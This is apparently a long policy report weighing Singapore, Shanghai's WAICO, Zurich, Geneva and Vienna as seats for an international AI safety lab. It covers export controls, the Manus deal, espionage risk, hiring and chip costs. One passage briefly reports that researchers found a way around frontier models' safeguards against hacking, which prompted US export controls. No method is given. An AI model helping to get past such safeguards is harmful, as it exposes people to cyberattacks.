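American and Chinese AI companies have expanded in Singapore at the same time. OpenAI opened an office there in 2024. In May 2026 it promised 300 million Singapore dollars ($234 million) for the country's AI industry and announced its first applied AI lab outside the United States. Google DeepMind has also opened a lab, and Anthropic has been advertising jobs in finance, product support and economic research, as Ang reports. Tencent and Alibaba use the city as a base for foreign business.

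Most of this work is not closely related to safety research. OpenAI's lab is meant to be a base for engineers who help customers install and adapt its products. Google DeepMind's work is more relevant, because in 2025 it was recruiting researchers in Singapore to work on reasoning in its Gemini models. Chinese companies offer AI specialists with doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year, according to Ang. A public lab could match those salaries more easily than Anthropic's top salaries in Zurich.

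The Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* reports that Chinese start-ups come to Singapore to reassure foreign customers that Beijing cannot reach their data, while American companies come to hire engineers who cannot easily get US visas. An executive whose company sells data to AI firms told Ang that some of his Chinese customers need local staff because their researchers cannot leave China without informing the government.

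Singapore therefore answers the main Chinese objection to Zurich, that nearly all the nearby companies are American. A lab could test an American model at Google's office and a Chinese one at Alibaba's on the same day, if both companies agreed. But having companies from both countries also makes people suspicious. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in the Milli Chronicle article that others may come to see the country as a grey zone for technology transfers. Officials in both Washington and Beijing already see it that way.

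### China undoes the sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and coding. Xiao Hong, a Chinese entrepreneur, founded the company in China in 2022. In July 2025 it moved its core team to Singapore and closed its Chinese business. Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026) attributes both steps to a US Treasury investigation of an American firm's investment in Manus. That December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

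China's commerce ministry began looking into the sale in January 2026. In March the media reported that Beijing had stopped two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). On April 27 China's planning agency banned the acquisition in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

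The agency used 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security. It had never used them to reverse a completed deal, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any company, and O'Melveny's lawyers think the agency chose that word to focus on the Chinese technology and people behind the Singaporean company.

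The order worked. In June Meta cut off Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data, The Business Times reported in *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

The Singaporean government did not comment publicly on China's decision to block the Meta-Manus deal until July 6. Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, then told a Singapore–China forum that the government had not needed to comment because nobody had broken Singaporean law. He added that a company's home government decides whether the company may move to Singapore, according to the China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He also said that Singapore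 respected the security concerns of both the United States and China.

Chee's position was reasonable, because China had acted under its own law against people and technology it considered Chinese, and Singapore had little to gain from a fight. But a lab in Singapore would face the same risk. If Beijing decided that a Chinese researcher's work there was sensitive technology, it could order her home, or stop her from leaving China after a family visit. A headquarters agreement binds only the host, so the lab would need a separate promise from China, before the first researcher arrived, about what Chinese citizens could bring with them, what they could publish and whether they could leave China again after a visit.

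### Washington cuts off foreign users

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice.

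The department reportedly acted after a US company warned that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered the order unprecedented, because the department had previously advised that using software remotely did not count as an export. The department exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls a few days later, as DW reported.

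An opposition member of parliament asked what Singapore would do if it happened again. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) replied that few local users needed the most advanced models and that it would keep access to several suppliers. It advised being "realistic" about export controls and geopolitics.

That is sensible for a country, but it would not help a safety lab, which could not study a dangerous American model by switching to a Chinese one. For almost three weeks, every non-American researcher at such a lab would have needed a license to use Mythos, whether the lab was in Singapore or Geneva. Before opening, the lab would need a standing license that named its foreign staff, preferably one that a commerce secretary could not cancel by letter.

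American companies also set limits. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that its ban on majority Chinese-owned customers covers their foreign subsidiaries because Chinese companies had been using these to reach its models. A growing number of the subsidiaries were in Singapore, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Employees of Ant, the Chinese payments company, later used Claude through a company network connected to its Singaporean business, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, and Anthropic moved to stop this too.

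Singapore's government does not appear to have taken a public position on a private company's choice of customers. An international lab has no owner, so the ban might not apply to it, but Anthropic's lawyers would probably want to know how many votes China held.

### Chips that pass through Singapore

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, and American officials began asking whether it had bought restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. Customers billed in Singapore provided about 18% of Nvidia's revenue that year, which made the question look more alarming than it was, because most of the chips went elsewhere. A Singaporean minister said that chips delivered to Singapore itself accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

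In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the law minister said they might contain Nvidia chips. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's export controls but will not let companies use its name to evade them. The fraud charges let prosecutors act under Singaporean law without formally enforcing American rules.

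A second case concerned Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted.

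Despite Singapore's cooperation, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Users with headquarters in the United States qualify for an exception, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chips for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department wanted to stop these companies from renting access abroad to chips they could not import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

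Neither Switzerland nor Austria was among the five countries. An American company's lab in Singapore can still import chips under the exception, but a joint US–Chinese lab there would need a license. The joint lab could instead rent machines from an American cloud company, but its experiments would then run on computers owned by a company that has to obey the US government, and China would have good reason to object.

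The rule also weakens the case for using Singapore as a Swiss lab's backup. The lab could store data there easily enough, but chips would be harder to get than in Switzerland.

### Entry and arrest

Foreign staff could start work in Singapore quickly. The Milli Chronicle reports that the authorities approve some work passes within days, and a law lets the government grant immunities to an international organization by order. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so a new government is less likely to reverse the arrangement than in most democracies. CERN's opponents tried to block it in a referendum in Geneva, but opponents of the lab could not do this in Singapore.

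American prosecutors can have people extradited from Singapore. In 2011 the United States asked Singapore to extradite four Singaporeans accused of export offenses. Singapore's courts allowed two to be extradited and released the other two, one of whom Indonesia later arrested and handed over to the United States. Switzerland has a clearer rule against extraditing people for breaking another country's trade controls, so a Chinese researcher worried about American chip laws might feel safer in Zurich.

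She might worry even more about going home. In 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of INTERPOL, flew from France to China and disappeared into custody. A Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. His position did not protect him, and it would not have if he had lived in Singapore.

### Spying

Singapore's security service is more capable than those of most small countries, and the law lets it detain suspects without trial. In 2017 the government expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor at the National University of Singapore, and accused him of working with a foreign government's intelligence agents to influence Singaporean policy. He denied it. The government never named the country, although most observers assumed it was China.

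Singapore was equally discreet in July 2025, when a minister disclosed that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Security researchers link the group to China, but the minister declined to name any country. An AI lab that lost a model to hackers might get excellent technical help from the government but no public support in blaming the thief.

China also has reason to distrust Singapore. In 2013 Australian newspapers, citing documents leaked by the former American contractor Edward Snowden, reported that Singaporean intelligence had helped Australia tap undersea cables. Australia shares intelligence closely with the United States. Chinese experts would therefore want to inspect the lab's communications and might insist on keeping the most sensitive models on machines with no outside connection.

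### Pressure from both sides

Singapore's trade is worth more than three times its annual output, so either power could hurt it quickly. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armored vehicles returning from an exercise in Taiwan. Beijing used the seizure to complain about Singapore's military ties with Taiwan, and Hong Kong kept the vehicles for two months. The United States put a 10% tariff on Singaporean goods in April 2025, despite a free trade agreement and an American trade surplus. Singapore also depends on American companies for its fighter jets and much of its foreign investment.

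Singapore has not given in entirely to either the United States or China. Its soldiers still train in Taiwan, and it still welcomes Chinese technology companies that Washington distrusts. But in the disputes over Manus, Mythos and chips, it avoided confronting the power concerned. A lab could expect the government to protect its building and pay Singapore's share of the budget on time, but not to argue publicly with Washington over a chip license or with Beijing over a missing researcher.

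Both powers are also recruiting Singapore for their own AI groups. In December 2025 a senior Singaporean official attended the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI. The summit issued a declaration on technology and economic security, which Singapore's digital ministry stressed was not binding (MDDI, 2026). China then invited Singapore to join WAICO, its new organization in Shanghai. In September 2026 the ministry told parliament that it was considering the invitation, and that comparing individual initiatives mattered less than "the overall relationships we have with each of our partners" (MDDI, 2026).

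## Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States has not signed WAICO's founding agreement, and neither have Singapore, Switzerland or Austria. Because WAICO has its seat in Shanghai, it offers some evidence of what happens when an AI body is based in one rival's territory. That evidence is hard to interpret because China also proposed the organization and gave it an agenda that suits Chinese priorities.

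### From proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had promised in its AI action plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November, after Trump had flown home. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the gap in digital technology and AI.

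Chinese officials named Shanghai as the likely seat of WAICO before any other country joined, so the first members only had to decide whether they could accept it. IIASA's founders, by contrast, argued about sites for years.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement there on July 16, 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres attended.

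### What the members agreed to

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonizing technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

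Xinhua reported three days after the signing that China wants WAICO to start with training, technology and joint research for developing countries. WAICO would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. None of this involves inspecting data centers or testing models for dangerous abilities, so WAICO looks more like a secretariat with a trade promotion office than an inspection agency or a safety lab.

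Xinhua also reported that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and that joining puts no "unnecessary" limits on their own AI development. The agreement has provisions on organs, decisions and membership, but neither Xinhua nor the foreign ministry explained how members will vote, who will pay or how many countries must ratify before it takes effect. The voting rules would matter most to a government worried about Chinese control, because China will rarely lose a vote if WAICO decides by majority and many of its members depend on Chinese loans and technology.

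WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). When a reporter asked how it would relate to the UN's AI bodies, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated China's support for the UN but described no formal link (Webull, 2026). Guterres nonetheless gave Beijing a useful endorsement by calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

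China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, making China the first country to ratify it. The Russian government published its acceptance on November 18 and, according to the Russian state news service Vesti, told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps a treaty's official papers. That role has limited significance, since the United States is the depositary of the IAEA's statute. As of December 5, there is no public sign that the agreement has taken effect, and in November China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organization into operation.

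### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Most sent ambassadors. The regional totals for July 16 come from Reuters, as cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

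| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China and 12 others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 countries, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

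That makes 37. By November, Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

No EU country was among the 37 signatories, although two official candidates for EU membership, Serbia and Georgia, signed. Britain and Canada did not. Singapore would not be the first Southeast Asian country to join, since Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have all signed.

The American government does not appear to have issued a formal response. At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva the week before, it had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. The American argument hardly applies to WAICO, which promises not to constrain anyone. Few big American technology companies took part in the Shanghai conference, according to TNW. But two months later the United States agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue with China,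 so WAICO evidently did not stop the two governments from talking.

### The arguments for and against Shanghai

Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries were badly underrepresented. The second complaint is well founded. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all of them.

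China can also offer these countries useful technology, including many of the best models that anyone can download. At the conference Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centers run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. The training offer is modest, since even if every place went to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year.

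There is also a reasonable case for putting the seat in Shanghai. Officials who want to learn how to use Chinese models would be near the people who build them, and an official from Cameroon may well find a Chinese visa easier to get than an American or Swiss one. China says any country is welcome, and countries that signed two weeks late still count as founding members.

Critics doubt that WAICO will do much. At a July discussion among AI policy specialists, which Tanner and colleagues summarized, speakers called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said it had no Western and few African participants. They were right about the lack of Western participants and, so far, of clear commitments, but more than a third of the original signatories were African.

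Standards are a more serious concern. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts matching technical standards will probably buy Chinese systems later. American companies have long benefited from standards in a similar way, so the objection is as much commercial as principled. It still gives the United States a reason to stay out of WAICO and discourage friendly countries from joining.

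Beijing would not let Taiwan join as a state, so WAICO will have to discuss access to computing power without the main maker of advanced chips.

### How much the seat explains

It is hard to tell whether governments stayed away because of Shanghai, Chinese leadership or what WAICO plans to do. A comparison with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013 and put in Beijing, helps a little. The United States urged its allies not to join, but Switzerland, Austria, Singapore and more than a dozen EU countries became founding members.

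A Chinese headquarters and leadership did not deter those governments in 2015. The bank offered their companies a chance at construction contracts and gave the governments a say over billions of dollars in loans. WAICO offers rich countries much less, since they would mostly provide training rather than receive it. Its agenda therefore probably explains much of the Swiss and Austrian absence, though European governments have also become warier of China since 2015.

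The United States, which also stayed out of the bank, is different because it presumably objects to joining almost any organization that China founded and leads. Moving WAICO to Geneva would probably not change that.

The seat would matter far more to the organization's staff. In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the Canadian who ran communications for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, resigned, left China at once and said Communist Party members dominated the bank from inside. Canada froze its dealings with the bank. The bank denied the claim, and its internal review found no evidence for it.

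Employees of private companies have fared worse. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years in prison for spying. China had widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. An American researcher in Shanghai who found that a Chinese model could help with cyberattacks would struggle to know whether the law covered her notes.

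These risks are small for an official on a two-week course, but they would make Shanghai unacceptable to the United States as the site of a joint safety lab. No American company would send an unreleased model there. Chinese researchers could raise similar objections to a lab in California.

Being based in China does not guarantee that an organization will do what Beijing wants. In March 2022 the infrastructure bank suspended its Russian business, and so did the New Development Bank in Shanghai, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China had not joined the sanctions on Russia, but both banks borrow heavily from international investors, who would have punished them for lending to Russia. WAICO will not face this pressure because it will have no such investors.

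### Groups without China

The United States and its allies have also set up AI groups without China. Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with a commitment to democratic values and now works through the OECD in Paris. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented American membership as a counterweight to China. Brazil and Serbia have joined both the partnership and WAICO.

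The network of AI safety institutes does work closer to that of a safety lab. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to share research and test models together. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

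China has never been a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It presented its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. The network has no permanent seat, so China's absence has nothing to do with location, and a neutral site would not by itself have brought China in.

The American-led Pax Silica coalition also excludes China. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other countries signed a wider statement there in favor of AI growth, a total close to WAICO's 38. Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles separately. Some specialists at the July discussion were no more impressed by Pax Silica than by WAICO, and asked what it had to offer. Many of its signatories wanted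 reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

Countries can sometimes work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia.

Some Western-led projects have admitted China. Britain invited it to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, where both China and the United States signed the declaration. The summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, whose first edition was published in January 2025. Experts nominated by the Chinese and American governments advised on that edition, and a British government institute provided the secretariat. Britain is a close American ally and not neutral, but China could accept this arrangement because the report drew on published research and gave Britain no access to Chinese secrets.

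### Whether WAICO helps or hurts a neutral site

WAICO could make it easier for China to accept a neutral site for another AI body. China already has the prestige of hosting a global AI organization, so it could agree to Geneva or Vienna without appearing to lose. The Soviet Union had its own physics institute at Dubna and still worked with CERN, and China stayed in the World Bank after founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. WAICO's members have also kept their freedom to cooperate with others.

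Once WAICO has staff, a budget and a building, Chinese officials will want to give it work. If the United States proposed a small office in Geneva to compare methods for testing models, China could answer that WAICO already deals with technical standards. Washington would probably reject that, and the two governments might spend a year arguing about which organization should do the job.

The effect probably depends on the kind of body. A new secretariat or standards office would overlap considerably with WAICO. An inspection agency would hardly overlap at all, because WAICO's announced functions don't include inspections, so China would give up little by putting the inspectors in Vienna. The same goes for a safety lab, at least until WAICO's promised joint research expands.

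Singapore could reduce the overlap by joining WAICO and bringing the safety network's testing methods to Shanghai. Washington might welcome that, or it might worry about what else Singapore was passing on.

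## Frontier AI talent and computing in the candidate cities

A secretariat could hire the people it needs in any of the four cities, and an inspection agency probably could too. A safety lab would find hiring much harder. The people who know frontier models best mostly work for a few companies, whose main research offices are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Chinese cities such as Beijing. Among the candidate hosts, Zurich has the best supply of researchers. But none of the four cities makes advanced chips, and a lab with Chinese members would probably need American permission to use many of them.

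### Four ways of counting AI researchers

The most direct measure of research is the number of authors at leading machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. It favors universities, because companies now leave much of their best work unpublished. The count includes a student with one minor paper but may miss someone who has spent three years on an unreleased model at Anthropic. Authors also tend to list an employer rather than a city, so analysts can easily credit California with a Google paper written in Zurich.

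The number of AI workers per head of population measures the size of a city's AI job market relative to its population. Analysts often calculate it from online job profiles, which undercount AI workers in Beijing because LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023. The profiles also include many people who don't work on frontier AI, such as those who install chatbots for banks. A small city can rank well with few AI workers, so the total number is more useful to a director with 150 posts to fill. Zurich, for example, ranks higher in Europe for the density of its AI engineers than for their number.

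Counts of safety researchers come closest to what the lab would want, but they depend heavily on the definition of safety research. ETH's research on extracting private data from models, for example, could count as AI safety or as ordinary computer security. The field is so small that classifying one research group differently can change a city's rank.

Net migration is the number of AI specialists who arrive minus the number who leave. A new graduate and the head of a research team each count as one. National figures also exclude moves within a country, so Switzerland's total would stay the same if half of Geneva's specialists left for Zurich.

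### What the country figures suggest

In its 2024 plan for a European "CERN for AI", the Centre for Future Generations cited a study that found 55% of top AI talent was in the United States and Britain. Europe produced 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, compared with 18% for the United States. Of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71% still worked there and more than 13% had left for the United States.

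These figures cover countries and continents, not cities, and they predate the hiring boom of 2025 and 2026. They suggest that Europe is better at training AI talent than at retaining it. This is partly an advantage for a European host, because some Europeans now working in California might welcome a reason to return.

The evidence supports only a rough ranking of the four cities. Zurich comes first because it has a strong university and large company offices. Singapore is probably second. Its company offices do more sales and product work than Zurich's, but it has a government-backed safety institute and regular contact with both American and Chinese researchers. Geneva is third, mainly because it is close to Lausanne, and Vienna is last. None of them comes close to the Bay Area's talent pool, from which a lab could in principle fill every post without anyone relocating. A lab could probably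 do the same in London or Beijing, although it would find few people from Chinese companies in London and few Americans in Beijing.

### Hiring 150 senior researchers

Suppose the lab needs 150 senior researchers, each able to lead a project on frontier models. Zurich might have 800 such people, assuming 500 at Google (one in ten of its roughly 5,000 local staff) and 300 at ETH and the other companies. The figures for the other cities are guesses relative to Zurich. The table shows how many of the 150 would have to move to each city if 5%, 10% or 20% of the suitable people already there joined the lab.

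| City | Suitable people (assumed) | Must move if 5% join | Must move if 10% join | Must move if 20% join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 800 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| Singapore | 400 | 130 | 110 | 70 |
| Geneva, with Lausanne | 200 | 140 | 130 | 110 |
| Vienna | 100 | 145 | 140 | 130 |

The largest uncertainty is the share of suitable people who would join the lab. It could be 2% or 25%, and nobody will know until the lab makes offers. Doubling the number of suitable people would have the same effect as doubling the share, but a few weeks of research could establish that number fairly well. The share matters most in Zurich, where the lab might need to bring in most of its senior staff or none of them. On any of these assumptions, at least 130 of the 150 senior staff would have to move to Vienna, or at least 110 to Geneva.

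Recruiting enough people from abroad could be difficult. If one in twenty of those approached said yes, a lab in Vienna would have to approach 2,800 people to fill 140 posts, and those 2,800 may be a large share of the qualified people in the world. A lab in Zurich would have to approach 1,400 to fill 70.

The pay bill is easier to estimate. Paying 150 people would cost 37.5 million Swiss francs a year at an assumed public-sector salary of 250,000 francs, somewhat below a full professor's pay at ETH. At 680,000 francs, the top of Anthropic's range in Zurich, they would cost 102 million. Both totals leave out pensions, bonuses and equity. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that companies such as Google DeepMind were offering the best researchers millions of dollars in equity. If ten of the 150 had to be paid 3 million francs each, the higher bill would rise to about 125 million.

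Singapore looks cheaper, though the saving would mostly apply to local hires. At $273,000, the highest salary Ang reported for AI specialists with doctorates at Chinese companies there, the bill would be about $41 million. But most of the staff would have to come from abroad, and someone leaving San Francisco will compare the offer with San Francisco pay.

Pay also affects the share who join. A lab that offered 250,000 francs to people earning two or three times as much should expect a share closer to 5% than to 20%.

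### Would good people move for a mission?

Some researchers do accept less money for work they think important. The Centre for Future Generations points to the British and American AI safety institutes, which hired the prominent researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano and then found it easier to attract others. ARIA, a British government research agency, similarly made Yoshua Bengio scientific director of a program on provably safe AI. Raiffa had a similar experience at Laxenburg, where each famous recruit attracted more.

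These examples show that a mission can persuade people to change jobs or take on a second one, but they are weaker evidence that it can persuade people to move their families abroad to a city like Vienna. Irving had been at Google DeepMind in London, so he could join the British institute without leaving the city. Bengio kept his base in Montreal.

Seventy-one percent of European-trained researchers stayed in Europe, and at least 13% left for America. These rates reflect whole careers rather than willingness to join a particular lab, and most of those who left probably did so for better pay, computers or colleagues. Still, the rates suggest that perhaps one in eight would cross an ocean for the right job. A lab would have to offer some of the same attractions, and its mission might make up for those it lacked.

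Before choosing a site, governments could cheaply survey a few hundred senior researchers in San Francisco, London and Beijing, asking which of the four cities they would move to, for how long and at what salary. The American National Academy of Sciences ran a similar survey before IIASA's founders chose Austria. The answers would be more useful than another ranking of cities, although people often say they would move and then don't.

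### A European design with one home for researchers

The Centre for Future Generations has published the most detailed design for a lab of this sort. It wants all the researchers in one "talent hub", because specialists are scarce and learn from each other when they work close together. The hub should be in a lively international city with good transport, plenty of amenities and an existing community of AI researchers. By that standard, Zurich and Singapore are both strong candidates.

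The separate computing sites, up to five of them, need space, fast internet connections and steady clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. The people using them do not have to live nearby. The Centre advises against spreading the chips over every member country, because thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results, and long distances slow that exchange.

The plan called for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors. It estimated a total cost of €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for the chips, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment, €5 billion for the connections between chips, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The energy figure looks high, since the plan's assumptions about price and use give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total.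 The 3,000 staff would cost an average of €500,000 a year each. At that average, the 150 senior researchers in the hiring example would cost €75 million a year.

A joint safety lab could be much smaller. With a twentieth of the chips, it would need about €1.2 billion for equipment and buildings and around 24 megawatts of power. Paying 150 senior researchers Anthropic's top Zurich salary for three years would cost about 306 million francs, roughly a quarter of the cost of the equipment and buildings, so skimping on researchers after buying the machines would be a false economy.

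The Centre wanted the lab to make trustworthy AI its main scientific goal. Three to ten research programs would pursue different approaches at once, so that the lab did not simply copy the companies. One might study how models work internally, and another might try to build systems that researchers could mathematically prove safe. Much of this work would suit a joint American–Chinese lab.

The Centre's follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), proposes giving ultimate control to member countries. The first members would be the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later on lower tiers without access to sensitive technology. Austria and Switzerland could therefore join early, and Singapore perhaps later. China would get the lowest tier at best, and the United States is not among the suggested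 founders either.

Even this European lab would depend on the US government. The Centre warned that renting chips from foreign cloud companies would create a dependency, but its plan relied on buying 200,000 American chips.

### What American rules now allow

The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and placed Singapore, Switzerland and Austria below the closest American partners. It would also have controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but left its text in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

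Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is located.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally repealed the tiers. Switzerland and Austria gained from this, because chips can no longer require a license simply for being shipped there. Singapore did not, because most buyers there now need a license.

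The Swiss and Austrian advantage may not last. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the commerce secretary can add any country to the list that includes Singapore after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The department also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The Swiss government would take that warning seriously, having just negotiated its way out of a 39% tariff.

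The new rule's controls on data centers that serve Chinese companies apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Austria's MUSICA supercomputer, which has roughly a thousand H100s, could cross the threshold if Chinese companies had access to the whole machine.

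Several details would matter to a lab:

- The threshold applies to linked data centers together. A lab could not avoid it by putting half its chips in Switzerland and half in Singapore if the two sites worked as one system.
- The control applies to later changes of use. A lab could not buy chips for its American and Swiss staff and then open them to a large Chinese company without a license.
- Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not free them from the control, however small their share of its value.

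The rule is about companies, so it may not cover a public lab whose Chinese member is an academy or a science foundation, as at IIASA. The lab might still be covered if it let Alibaba or Huawei test models on its machines. Its lawyers would want a written answer from the Commerce Department on whether the rule applies before the lab ordered any chips. The department is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so a government that hopes to host such a lab could ask now for an exemption for international research bodies.

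### Would Washington agree to a lab with Chinese staff?

The United States probably would not license advanced chips for a lab with Chinese researchers at the moment, at least not enough for a large cluster. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A president who licensed thousands of chips for such a lab would have to defend the decision against members of his own party.

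The administration seems comfortable discussing AI with China while keeping chips from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also the main American negotiator in the AI talks. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The administration can keep both policies if the two countries only hold a dialogue, but a joint lab with a big computing cluster would force it to choose between them.

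An export license is a political decision, and a later government could decide differently. Washington let British computers go to the Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov once it had safeguards on their use. An AI lab could offer better safeguards by keeping the chips in a locked building with American inspectors and using software to log every job. A few hundred chips would also be much easier to approve than ten thousand, and would be enough for useful work on smaller models.

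China might prefer to supply its own chips, made by Huawei. Chinese and American models could then run in separate rooms, each on its own country's machines. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. So the lab would need American permission for the Chinese chips too, or at least a promise not to punish the people who used them.

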